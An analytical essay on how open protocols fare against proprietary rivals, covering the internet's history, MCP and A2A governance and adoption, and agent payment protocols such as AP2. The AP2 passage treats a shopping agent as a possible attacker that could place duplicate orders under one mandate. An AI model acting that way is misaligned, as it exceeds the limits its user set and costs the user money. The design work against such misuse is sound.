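The internet's fame makes open protocols look more successful than they were, but other famous cases can make them look less successful. Open protocols did badly in instant messaging, phones and social networks, which are famous because billions of people use them. Many of the protocols that machines use to check passwords or assign addresses are open, but few people have heard of them.

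The contests also influenced one another. TCP/IP and email had the same American funding, came with the same Unix systems and shared many early users. Each new internet connection made email more useful, and email gave people a reason to connect. XMPP lost twice in messaging, for partly similar reasons. If TCP/IP and email count as one contest and the two XMPP defeats as another, open protocols won one of nine, and the estimate falls to 0.18.

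The count of open and proprietary wins depends most on which layer is being judged. A WhatsApp message travels over TCP/IP, in a format derived from XMPP, on a network that Meta controls. That is an open win if judged by how packets travel, but a proprietary win if judged by who may join the network. The winners of all four contests counted as proprietary wins use TCP/IP when they operate online.

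Counting the internet's protocols separately would give a much higher figure. Thaler and Aboba list fifteen examples of successful ones, including the domain name system and DHCP, which gives a computer its address when it joins a network. Three of the fifteen (IPv4, TCP and SMTP) are already in the count. Adding the other twelve as wins would give 14 out of 23, or 61 per cent. But they don't say which protocols had to beat a proprietary rival, and several succeeded largely because IP did. ARP, for example, finds the hardware address that belongs to an IP address on a local network, so it spread wherever IP did.

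Some of the outcomes are debatable too. Email would count as a hybrid if we judged it by who runs the mailboxes, because Google and Microsoft now run so many. That change alone would lower the strict estimate from 0.23 to 0.15. The Language Server Protocol could count as an open win, because Microsoft can't stop an editor and a server from connecting. That change alone would raise the estimate from 0.23 to 0.31.

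Both open wins were in contests that began in the 1980s, when most people on the internet worked for universities, governments or technology companies. Open protocols won none of the nine later contests. This could mean that conditions have changed permanently, or only that the later cases include too many consumer services.

### Eight cases from internet engineers

Thaler and Aboba's study provides a second sample that helps to check these results. They wrote it for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's long-term technical direction, and scored eight cases on factors that might explain their early success. Five of those factors appear below.

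| Case | Real need | Benefit to lone adopters | Free code | Open specification | Open maintenance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP, against Gopher and FTP | Yes | Yes | Servers yes; browsers at first only for academics | Yes | Later | Success |
| IPv4, against IPX | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| SSH, for secure logins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later | Later | Success |
| Inter-domain multicast | Unclear | Poor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failure |
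| WAP, for web access on early mobile phones | Unclear | Poor | No | No | No | Failure |
| WEP, for encrypting Wi-Fi | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, except for its cipher | Yes | Success |
| RADIUS, against TACACS+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Later | Success |
| NAT, for sharing an internet address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |

Six of the eight cases had free code, and all of those except inter-domain multicast succeeded. Of the two without free code, WEP succeeded and WAP failed. This is only weak evidence that free code helps, because if the six successes were distributed at random among the eight cases, a result at least this favourable to free code would occur 46 per cent of the time.

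WEP succeeded even though it was neither fully open nor well designed. Its cipher, RC4, was restricted, and WEP used it so badly that networks were left insecure. But wireless networks had no other built-in protection, and each owner could switch WEP on without waiting for anyone else. WAP had neither advantage. It required royalties on two patents, taking part in its development cost $27,000, and adding a new site often required a phone company's help.

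Thaler and Aboba conclude that a protocol's initial success depends most on meeting a real need and being useful to early adopters. Open specifications and free code matter when competing protocols are about equally useful and easy to deploy. Good design and an open process for maintaining the protocol don't seem to matter at the start, though both may help a successful protocol keep growing.

RADIUS and TACACS+ are rival protocols that network equipment uses to check who may log in. Both met a need, and an organisation could adopt either on its own. TACACS+ was better designed in most respects, but RADIUS had a public specification and free code first, and it won. Thaler and Aboba also credit RADIUS's open maintenance, although by their own scoring that came later.

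IPv4 doesn't fit the ranking well either. Thaler and Aboba say that early adopters of IPv4 gained no benefit until others joined, but that networks were then small enough for everyone to switch on the same day. The table of contests instead gives TCP/IP a "yes", because a company could use it to connect its own machines even if no other company did. Thaler and Aboba also report that many people consider free code the main reason IPX lost to IPv4, even though IPX's original design was arguably better.

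The sample can't settle the matter, because Thaler and Aboba say they included only enough cases to justify their conclusions, and cases chosen to illustrate a list of factors will fit it. The two also judged how much each protocol was needed after they knew whether people had adopted it, which may have made the widely used ones seem more needed.

### Why HTTP beat Gopher

Gopher, which the University of Minnesota released in 1991, presented internet documents as menus and was for a time a serious rival to the web. Thaler and Aboba attribute HTTP's victory mainly to what the web could do. Web pages could include forms, which made online business possible, and a new site didn't have to register as a Gopher site did. Early browsers could also open Gopher and FTP addresses, so people could try the web without giving up either.

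Others blame Gopher's decline on fees. In 1993 the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge some organisations for its Gopher server software, while CERN, the physics laboratory where the web began, gave its software away. In *Why Protocols Fail*, a message to a mailing list of internet researchers, Spero (2003) considered the fees by far the most important reason. Since nearly every program that could use Gopher could also use other protocols, "people shifted protocols without a backwards glance".

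Both explanations for Gopher's decline, its fees and its missing features, depend on the programs that could open both Gopher and the web. If people had needed a separate program for each, many would probably have put up with the fees or missing features for longer. Multi-homing made it easy to leave Gopher, just as routers that carried several protocols had made it easy to leave SNA.

The count excludes Gopher's contest with the web because Gopher's specification was also public. The contest is still useful evidence about free code, because Gopher lost its users soon after its developers tried to start charging. The web was also improving quickly, so the fees may have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

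### Larger samples of internet standards

The IETF publishes its standards in a series called RFCs ("requests for comments"). In *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (2017), Nikkhah, Mangal and colleagues used expert judgements to label 251 RFCs, published from 1983 to 2011, as widely deployed or not. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues reused these labels in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (2021) and reported how well a model would score by always guessing "deployed". That score implies that about 61 per cent of the RFCs were labelled widely deployed.

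This is far above 23 per cent, but it measures something else, since an RFC could succeed without beating a proprietary rival. Many RFCs only extend or replace an earlier standard that people already use. The sample also can't show whether openness helps, because every RFC is public.

McQuistin and colleagues' more detailed analysis of 155 of the RFCs provides evidence about coordination. RFCs were more likely to be deployed if they required changes only at the two ends of a connection or had no established rival, and less likely if they might require changes across the whole internet. The earlier paper *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015) found that working with older versions was essential for extensions and new versions but not for new protocols.

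*Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018* (Huitema, 2021) uses random selection, the best protection against choosing only famous cases. Of 20 RFCs drawn from the 209 published that year, Huitema rated deployment as high for three and medium for six. Three had some deployment, three had one known implementation, and four had unknown deployment. The last was an opinion piece with nothing to deploy. Huitema warns that the sample is too small for calculating ratios and that it leaves out every proposal abandoned before publication. Because of that omission, even this random sample makes open protocols look more successful than they were.

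### Research on standards battles

Management scholars have studied these contests for decades, but they have little direct evidence on openness. *Factors for winning interface format battles* (van de Kaa, van den Ende and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 127 publications and found 29 factors that might help a format win, including how tightly a company protects its format from imitation. It found 23 theoretical studies arguing that a more open policy helps, because other companies can then make compatible products. But the owner often earns less from a format that anyone can use.

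Only 15 of the 127 publications tested their ideas quantitatively, and only one of those 15 included openness. That study covered 63 office products and consumer goods, and measured whether any dominant design emerged, not whether the open one won. The belief that openness helps a standard win therefore rests mostly on theory and individual cases.

For their 2025 study, van de Kaa and de Vries asked three academics to compare factors in five phases, from early research to the period after a standard has won. The researchers don't single out openness as one of the most important factors in any phase. They emphasise learning and money at the start, flexibility once there is a prototype, and price once a standard has won. This is only weak evidence against openness, because it comes from so few people. One of them was also quite inconsistent when comparing groups of factors for the decisive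 phase, with an inconsistency score of 0.50 against the method's limit of 0.17.

Case studies give mixed results. *Factors for winning format battles* (van de Kaa and de Vries, 2014) draws on interviews with people involved in three contests. In home wireless networking, Wi-Fi beat HomeRF and a European format called DECTPRS. HomeRF failed partly because a single company controlled part of its specification, but DECTPRS was about as open as Wi-Fi and also lost. In home cinema sound, Dolby's proprietary format, AC-3, beat one from MPEG, a standards group. Dolby had won over Hollywood's film studios first, while MPEG had limited itself by keeping its format compatible with an older one.

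Both researchers chose only contests that had already produced a winner, so their study can't show how often no standard wins. Van de Kaa (2025) made the same choice in *Sacrificing uniformity*, which compares Bluetooth with IrDA, an infrared standard. Bluetooth's developers released more new versions and Bluetooth won, which van de Kaa takes as an early sign that flexibility helps. Bluetooth's success could also have led to the new versions, since companies have more reason to keep improving a standard that people are buying.

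Each standards contest happens only once, so Papachristos and van de Kaa (2020), in *A System Dynamics Model of Standards Competition*, used a simulation to test whether different conditions would have changed the results. Their simulation reproduced four contests, including Wi-Fi against HomeRF. After varying the conditions, they concluded that the outcomes came from many factors acting together. The model may not predict other contests, because it was designed to reproduce these four known results.

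These studies add three contests to the count. If RADIUS and Wi-Fi are open wins and AC-3 is a proprietary one, open protocols won four of fourteen contests. That raises the strict estimate from 0.23 to 0.31, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.51. RADIUS and Wi-Fi also show that open protocols kept winning after the 1980s, at least in technology that most users never think about.

### Which conditions went with winning

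Outcomes differed most by whether an adopter benefited from the open protocol even when no one else used it. Such lone adopters clearly benefited in four contests (TCP/IP, email, Android and the Language Server Protocol), and all four ended in an open win or a hybrid. They gained little or nothing in six others. Proprietary protocols won four of these, and the other two became hybrids with the help of powerful organisations. Governments and central banks backed UPI and Pix, while phone companies, Google and eventually Apple adopted RCS.

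If this condition had nothing to do with the outcome, all four proprietary wins would fall among those six contests only about one time in 22. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because with seven conditions, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would do this well by luck. If TCP/IP were scored "no" on this condition, as Thaler and Aboba scored IPv4, the chance for this condition alone would rise to about one in nine. The larger study by McQuistin and colleagues is better evidence for the pattern, because it found something similar in a separate set of cases.

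No open protocol won where operators needed a central way to handle fraud and abuse. TCP/IP and email won before abuse became a serious problem. But abuse grew as the internet opened to the public, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed in the 1990s.

The largest firm's interest in connecting predicts outcomes less well than the theory suggests. It predicts AOL's behaviour well, but IBM also opposed compatibility, and TCP/IP still won. Unlike AOL, IBM and the card networks could not block their rivals. Whether the largest firm can refuse a connection may therefore be a better predictor than whether it wants to. These cases can't test that idea, because it came from looking at their results.

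The open side had free code in both open wins, but also in three of the four proprietary wins, so free code alone doesn't explain the outcomes. WhatsApp even used free XMPP code to build a closed network. Free code may be necessary for an open win, and RADIUS and Gopher suggest that it can decide a contest between otherwise similar rivals, but it clearly isn't enough when people can't reach their friends on the open network.

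Control of identity doesn't distinguish the protocols that won from those that lost either. Phone numbers helped WhatsApp, a proprietary service, even though no messaging company controls them and they ought to have favoured open protocols. The AT Protocol gives users portable identities, but that hasn't been enough for it to beat X and Threads.

Public money supported both open protocols that won, but it also supported KQML, and governments spent years promoting OSI. Government support helped when it gave people a working service, as with TCP/IP and Pix, but not when it only changed what agencies bought, as with OSI.

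The pace of change in a technology is a better guide to who ends up in control than to whether the specification is open. Phone messaging, mobile operating systems, instant payments and code editors all changed quickly, and in each case one firm or body came to control changes to the winning system. Wi-Fi is the exception in the wider research. Its developers released 15 versions while HomeRF's released one, so an open committee isn't always slow.

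The seven conditions don't explain why hardly anyone used KQML or FIPA's language. Both had free code and public money, and neither faced a dominant firm. But neither met a real need, the factor Thaler and Aboba put first. The conditions omit need because a contest usually begins only once people want what the protocols do.

Counting only contests with favourable conditions gives a higher but very uncertain base rate. TCP/IP, email and the Language Server Protocol all benefited lone adopters, had free code from early on and had little need to deal with abuse. Open protocols won two of those three contests and none of the other eight, so the estimated chance of winning is 0.60 with these conditions and 0.10 without them. The interval for the favourable group runs from 0.25 to 0.90. The conditions also seem predictive partly because they fit the cases already in the table.

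CORBA shows the risk of relying too much on these three conditions. It came close to meeting them all, although its free code arrived late. If it were counted in the favourable group, open protocols would have won two of the four cases there. CORBA lacked a simple design that worked before the committee approved it, which isn't one of the seven conditions either.

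## MCP and A2A

MCP connects an AI agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets an agent hand work to another agent. Both have public specifications and free code, and both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the Linux Foundation. Developers already use MCP widely. A2A has an impressive list of supporters, but there is much less evidence that companies use it to connect their agents to other companies' agents.

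### One task through both protocols

Suppose Ana asks her company's agent to get a German contract translated. The contract is in the company's document store, which has an MCP server, a small program through which agents can use the store. A translation agency has an agent that accepts work over A2A. Ana's agent first gets the contract over MCP:

1. The application that runs Ana's agent asks the MCP server what it offers. The server returns a list of tools, with a name, a plain-language description and the required inputs for each.
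2. The application passes the list to the language model, which chooses a tool called read_document and supplies the contract's title.
3. The application sends the call to the server.
4. The server finds the contract and returns it in a structured reply.

In simplified form, the call in step 3 looks like this:

```
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "read_document",
              "arguments": { "title": "Weber contract" } } }
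```

Every MCP server accepts calls in this format, so the application's developer doesn't have to write new code for each tool. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining MCP*, describes an advertising assistant that uses the same cycle to read campaign reports. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) states that, besides tools, a server can offer resources (data to read) and prompts (reusable instructions).

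Ana's agent then sends the contract to the agency over A2A. The steps follow Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*:

1. Ana's agent fetches the agency's agent card, a file at a standard address on the agency's website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to send requests and how callers must prove who they are.
2. Ana's agent logs in by one of those methods and sends a message with the contract attached.
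3. The agency's agent creates a task and returns its identifier. It could answer a quick question directly, without creating a task.
4. Ana's agent checks the task's state from time to time, keeps a connection open for updates, or leaves an address where the agency can notify it.
5. The agency's agent returns the translation as an "artifact", A2A's term for a result.

A task is always in one of eight states:

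| State | What it could mean here |
|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | The agency's agent has received the job |
| WORKING | The translation is in progress |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | The agency needs to know how to spell a name |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | The agency needs a password for a protected appendix |
| COMPLETED | The translation is ready |
| FAILED | The file turned out to be damaged |
| CANCELED | Ana's agent called off the job |
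| REJECTED | The agency doesn't translate contracts |

The last four states are final, so if Ana finds a mistake in the finished translation, her agent has to open a new task, though it can group the two under a shared identifier. The agency's agent may use MCP to consult its own dictionaries, but Ana's agent sees only what the agency chooses to return.

A2A's messages, unlike FIPA's, don't depend on what an agent believes. Both companies can check their records to see which state the agency reported and when. But COMPLETED only means the agency's agent has declared the job finished, and the translation could still be bad.

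The Agentic AI Foundation explains that developers can send A2A messages in three formats and that a task works the same way in each. This choice creates a small version of OSI's problem with options, because two agents that follow A2A can't communicate if they have no format in common. However, each agent's card shows in advance which formats it accepts.

### What the protocols leave open

MCP standardises how tools are called, but not the tools themselves. One document store may have a read_document tool, while another has get_file, with different inputs. A language model can usually cope by reading the descriptions, which the software agents of the 1990s couldn't do. Some industries still want shared vocabularies and have built them on top of MCP. AdExchanger's *Understanding MCP* gives the example of AdCP, which covers advertising tasks such as setting up a campaign.

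A2A leaves more undecided because it connects agents that may have different owners. It doesn't define how agents negotiate, resolve conflicts or reach a consensus, according to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026). If the agency's agent asked for an extra day, A2A could carry the request and the reply, but it has no rule for what counts as agreement. Companies also need separate arrangements to establish that an agent has legal authority to act for them, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out.

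The data company Eon found two other gaps when it used A2A in production. Its assistant, Buzz, passes questions to specialist agents, and three of these had to move out of the main program. Eon connected them with A2A so it wouldn't have to design a message format for each. But according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, A2A didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. In Ana's case, the agency would know that her company's agent had sent the contract, but not whether Ana or an intern had asked it to. Eon's team says it would choose A2A again.

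Neither protocol specifies who is allowed to call whom. In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), Kevin Paige, head of information security at C1.ai, compares them to a dial tone, which doesn't establish who has the right to make the call. For example, when a task stops at AUTH_REQUIRED, Ana's agent has to get the password outside A2A.

These gaps aren't necessarily mistakes. IP also required very little of the networks beneath it, which made it easy to adopt. But somebody has to fill the gaps, and a company whose product becomes the usual way to check identities or permissions could control access without owning either protocol.

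### From rival projects to one foundation

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Its competitor OpenAI added MCP to its software kit for building agents in March 2025 and to ChatGPT's developer mode that September, according to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*. The two companies later co-wrote an extension to MCP.

MCP connects applications to tools, not the users of one application to the users of another. By supporting it, OpenAI got the tools that people had written for Anthropic's Claude without giving anyone access to ChatGPT's users. It therefore had less reason to resist than Katz and Shapiro's model might seem to predict for a company with far more users than Anthropic. AOL would have given up much more by opening its messaging service, because the service's main attraction was the people on it.

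Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partners. In June it gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, listing neutral governance among its aims. IBM had released the Agent Communication Protocol in March for much the same purpose, but merged it into A2A in August. Both protocols were open, so this doesn't count as a contest between open and proprietary standards.

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) when the foundation launched in December 2025. OpenAI and the payments company Block each contributed a project too. A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026 and moved to the AAIF in August, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). By then the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*.

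Companies don't have to choose between MCP and A2A. With Microsoft's agent framework, a developer can build an agent once and make it available over MCP, A2A and the messaging app Telegram (Smith, 2026, *One Agent, Every Channel*). Several companies told VentureBeat, for *The interoperability breakthrough*, that they expected to support MCP alongside other protocols. Such multi-homing makes it easy to try a new protocol and to leave an old one, as happened with Gopher.

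### Counting servers, downloads and supporters

By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, according to a count that Bucknall and colleagues cite. They note that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers. The comparison exaggerates how much faster MCP has grown, because an internet host in the 1980s was often an expensive machine with many users, while an MCP server is a small program that may have no users.

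The word "potential" also matters. Anthropic reported just over 10,000 active public servers at the end of 2025, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). The number may have grown in two months, but most of the difference probably comes from what each count includes. UDDI's public registry likewise had far more entries than working services.

The website veda.ng found that people and machines downloaded MCP's Python kit 328 million times and its JavaScript kit 198 million times in the 30 days to 9 August 2026. A2A's Python kit had 14 million downloads. The site found only 803 downloads of a JavaScript package called "a2a", but that number is of little use because developers may get A2A under other names.

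Downloads overstate use because most of them happen without anyone deciding to download anything. Automated tests often reinstall a program's components on every run, so a small team that runs 50 tests a day can account for 1,500 downloads a month. Other companies' agent kits also include MCP's kit, and a developer who installs one may never use MCP. The ratio between the two protocols is more informative because the same distortions affect both. MCP leads A2A by about 23 to 1 in the Python figures.

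A2A's backers most often measure its progress by the number of organisations supporting it, which grew from more than 50 to more than 150 in its first year. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) says that organisations use A2A in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT, but it doesn't name a customer. A company can support a protocol by adding it to a product, or just by endorsing it, before any of its customers have tried it.

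Rijo reports much weaker adoption in a caption, with only 5 of 22 AI firms using A2A. This doesn't contradict the longer list, which covers different companies. The figure's meaning depends on which 22 firms were sampled and what counts as use. For example, a company that sells language models may have little need for A2A, while one that sells business software may need it to work with other suppliers' agents.

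Agent cards should be better evidence, since a company publishes one only if it wants other agents to find its own. The directory APIs.io, in *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers with cards and judges 258 cards valid. The count of valid cards may be too low, because APIs.io fails cards for using a field called supportedInterfaces, which Rijo describes as part of the current format. Many of the providers are small specialists, such as Sirenic, which sells European company records.

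None of the 28 large consumer and business websites that veda.ng checked had an agent card. In March 2026, the advertising industry's agent registry contained ten MCP servers and no A2A agents, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's agent registry hits 10 with Amazon* (2026). Both samples are small, and neither would include agents that companies use privately.

The strongest public example comes from China, where Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant on its HarmonyOS phones, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is adding support so that people can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call. This is a better test of A2A than Eon's assistant because these agents belong to different companies, while Eon owned all the agents it connected.

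### How agents find one another

A standard address for agent cards helps only if Ana's agent already knows the agency's website. Otherwise, the agent has to search a directory for a translator, and A2A doesn't define how directories should respond to search queries. MCP has an official registry of public servers, but many developers find servers through other lists.

In summer 2026, engineers from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, published Agentic Resource Discovery to help agents find services. Cisco, Nvidia, Salesforce and others contributed. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists other agent protocols, such as AGNTCY, which began at Cisco and covers discovery and identity, and the Agent Network Protocol. David Mooter, an analyst at Forrester, told Branscombe that organisations were engaged in a "land grab".

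Branscombe explains all this activity by arguing that whoever controls how services are found also influences which ones are easy to find. Suppose ten agencies offer equally good translations, but AI agents usually hire the first one listed in a directory. The directory's owner could then charge for first place, even though all ten agencies use the same open protocol. Publishing agent cards on companies' own websites gives no directory that power, but someone still has to search the cards.

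Companies may also have reasons not to publish a card. Along with agent cards, veda.ng looked for llms.txt, a text file with instructions for language models on how to read a site, and found it on 12 to 14 of the 28 websites. Such a file costs almost nothing and can't do anything by itself. An agent card advertises a working agent that strangers can ask to take actions, and that agent needs testing, staff and protection against misuse. A shop may also prefer customers to use its own assistant, where it can recommend products and learn what they want.

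These obstacles resemble UDDI's more than the early web's. People put up web pages because they wanted strangers to read them, but companies have spent years trying to keep bots out.

### Who decides what changes

Two lead maintainers have the final say over MCP. They hold the position for life unless they resign, and only they can propose changes to how the project is run. Six core maintainers below them make technical decisions. Anyone may contribute, but contributors can't vote out a lead maintainer. In PyTorch, a widely used AI programming toolkit with similar leadership, a large enough majority of core maintainers can remove the leader.

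The AAIF's board controls the foundation's budget and considers new projects. Its seats depend on how much a member pays, as Bucknall and colleagues found in its charter:

| Membership tier | Seats on the board | Seats on the technical committee |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | One for each member | One for each member |
| Gold | One for the whole tier | None |
| Silver and associate | None | None |

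The charter allows at most eight platinum members. Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held all eight places since the foundation's launch. They therefore have eight of the board's nine seats, while more than 240 other members share one seat or have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, including any increase in the limit on platinum members.

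Fees also determine influence at other Linux Foundation bodies, but less strictly. PyTorch's foundation allots one board seat for every three gold members and up to three seats for silver members as a group. Bucknall and colleagues did not find a cap on platinum members or a similar veto at either of the two foundations they used for comparison.

The IETF has no members and charges no fee for a say in its decisions. Each year it draws ten people at random from its regular participants, and they choose its leaders. Attending three of the last five meetings is enough to qualify for the draw. Twenty qualified people can also start a process to remove a leader, but the removal requires a three-quarters majority of another randomly chosen committee.

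Critics say the IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. Everyone formally takes part as an individual, but large companies can pay people to work on standards full time. The most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of drafts in the 2010s. Other critics describe a confrontational culture that drives away non-profit organisations. The IETF's open rules don't give participants equal influence, but they do provide a way to replace leaders they dislike, which MCP contributors lack.

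The AAIF defends its model by arguing that competitors won't build on a protocol that one of them owns. A2A's supporters include many direct competitors, and the foundation argues that they stay together only because no single company is in charge. The A2A Protocol project's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) adds that neutral governance protects developers from being locked in to one supplier. This fairly describes A2A's change of ownership, but it doesn't answer the objection that eight companies can control the foundation together.

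A small leadership may also be faster and more consistent, as the contrast between OSI's committees and Microsoft's control of the Language Server Protocol suggests. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power might even help MCP's leaders improve its security. They worry that only the three-year veto has an end date, but they don't accuse anyone of abusing their power.

MCP is open source, so unhappy developers could start their own version, and MCP has no equivalent of Google's Play Store to hold them back. They would still need other companies to adopt their version, and most of the obvious candidates already belong to the AAIF.

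If MCP won under its present rules, it would count as a hybrid rather than an open win. Companies can join the AAIF but can't get an equal vote, and MCP has two lead maintainers, whom others can join only by invitation.

### The price of changing later

A protocol's maintainers can change it most freely while it has few users. If a change took two hours of work per server, updating 1,000 servers would take 2,000 hours. Updating 70,000 would take 140,000 hours, spread across owners who may not have heard about the change.

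A2A has already made one such change. Its first stable version altered the format of many messages, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. For example, "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", so developers had to update any software that looked for the old word. Agents now state which version they use, so a mismatch at least produces a clear error.

Dropping an old method has been harder for MCP. In March 2025 it introduced an optional way for applications to register with a server automatically. Many developers implemented it badly, and one test cited by Bucknall and colleagues found flaws in 96.6 per cent of the servers examined. MCP adopted a different method that November but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

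In a second case, the company OX Security reported in April 2026 that MCP's official kits pass certain commands to a computer's operating system without checking them. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of that type from starting until its developer updated it. Anthropic replied that the kits were working as intended and that application developers were responsible for checking the commands.

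Changing a protocol after it is widely used can be slow. IPv6, for example, still serves only about half of internet users. MCP should be easier to change than IP, because a few companies make most of the applications that use it, but the owners of tens of thousands of servers would also have to cooperate.

### Official standards work

Public bodies have started working on agent standards, but they are following the companies. NIST, which promoted OSI in the 1980s, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It has supported a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and permissions and a request for comments on security. Neither requires anyone to use a particular protocol. Bucknall and colleagues welcome NIST's cooperation with industry projects because they expect a slow formal process would be overtaken.

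NIST's focus on identity and permissions is sensible, since MCP and A2A both leave large parts of these to their users. The initiative also aims to secure American dominance in the technology, which may make other countries less willing to adopt its results. The International Telecommunication Union and a Chinese government research academy are developing their own agent standards.

At the IETF, a group called DAWN (Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities) is looking at how agents can find one another. Arkko, Kuehlewind and Kandoi (2026), three engineers at Ericsson, wrote a survey of existing methods in July. A survey is an early step, so companies may settle on a method before the IETF publishes a standard. The W3C has hosted a community group on agent protocols since 2025, but such groups publish proposals, not official W3C standards.

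### The seven conditions

| Condition | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to lone adopters | Yes: one server can reach users of Claude, ChatGPT and many other applications | Some inside one company; little between companies until others publish agents |
| Free working code | Yes, from the start | Yes, from the start |
| Largest firm's interest in connecting | In favour: AI companies gain tools without sharing their users | Mixed: cloud companies support it, but firms with their own assistants may not want outside agents |
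| Control of identity and contacts | Owners control their servers' addresses, but registries influence which ones people find | Companies publish cards on their own domains; nobody controls discovery yet |
| Need for central handling of abuse | Low for a company's own tools, higher for public servers | High when agents accept work from strangers |
| Public money or mandate | Little: NIST's work is voluntary | Little |
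| Pace of change | Fast: two people have the final say | Fast: the first stable version broke older software |

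## Agent payments, shopping and access to websites

An agent that shops needs more than MCP and A2A. It has to agree on an order, prove that its user approved the purchase, and pay. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have published several protocols for these steps. But a shop can still block an agent, and Amazon has gone to court to keep one off its site.

### A coat for at most $100

Suppose Ana asks her agent to buy a waterproof coat from either of two shops for at most $100, and then goes to bed. With the protocols that Google started, the purchase would go like this:

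1. Finding the coat: each shop publishes a profile at a standard address on its website, much like an agent card. Ana's agent uses it to search the shop's catalogue through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which a council of ten companies controls.
2. Checkout: the agent asks for the coat in Ana's size, and the shop returns a signed order with the price. These messages also follow UCP. They can travel over an ordinary web connection, MCP or A2A, and a shop can advertise UCP in its agent card, as Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, explain.
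3. Authorisation: the agent proves that Ana allowed the purchase, using the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its work on replacing passwords, in April 2026.
4. Payment: the company that holds Ana's card details checks the authorisation and releases a payment credential. The shop's payment processor then charges the card under the card network's rules.
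5. Liability: AP2's signed records show what each side agreed to, but card rules and consumer law still decide who bears a loss.

### What the signatures prove

In AP2, a "mandate" is a signed authorisation. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies how it may pay. If Ana is awake, she approves the final order herself. If she will be asleep, she signs "open" mandates beforehand that contain her limits and her agent's public key. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular coat, and the shop checks both signatures and compares the order with her limits.

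Both closed mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed order. As with SET, the payment companies can therefore match the payment to the order without seeing what Ana bought. If the same order always produced the same hash, a payment company could work out what she bought by computing the hash for every coat in the catalogue until one matched. AP2 prevents this by requiring a kind of signature that includes a random number, so the hash varies.

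AP2's designers treated the shopping agent as a potential attacker because it runs on a language model. The screen where Ana gives her approval must therefore use ordinary software, as must the checks by the shop and the payment companies. The agent also must not try a second order under the same mandate until it receives a rejection of the first. An agent that broke this rule could order a coat from each of two shops, and neither would know about the other order. The company that holds Ana's card details might notice, since both requests would pass through it.

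Software can check that a coat costs $95 and comes from a permitted shop. But if the agent mistakes a water-resistant coat for a waterproof one, Ana can end up with the wrong coat even when every signature is valid, the shop has delivered what it promised, and no thief has used her card.

AP2's current version leaves the procedure for such disputes to others. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* reports that an earlier version included an illustrative table showing who would be liable in various cases, including when an agent picks the wrong item. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, expects signed evidence to improve dispute resolution. Such evidence should help most when an agent exceeds its limits and least when the agent stays within them but chooses badly.

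### Other ways to check out and pay

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, often shortened to ACP, in September 2025. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol had the same abbreviation. In the original version of OpenAI and Stripe's protocol, the buyer confirms an order in ChatGPT, which sends the shop a payment token limited to that shop and the order amount. The shop then charges the buyer and ships the goods as usual.

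OpenAI had revamped ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which used the protocol, by March 2026. The blog post *UCP Wins the Agentic Commerce Governance Layer* (bayesiansapien, 2026) argues that the protocol failed because it couldn't handle the complexity of retail, while UCP covers everything from finding a product to what happens after the sale. That is one blogger's judgement, but Stripe did join UCP's council in April.

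The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in 2025, which uses HTTP's long-neglected 402 code. If an agent requests a paid weather report, the server replies with 402 and a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request. This suits payments of a cent or less, for which card fees are too high. But no card network can reverse the payment if the report is useless.

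The card networks have their own schemes. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests so that a shop can check whether Visa has approved the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. American Express offers developers a separate kit. Mastercard also worked with Google to develop Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user authorised, and contributed it to FIDO alongside AP2.

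| Protocol | Public specification | Free code | Free licence | Change control | Network entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
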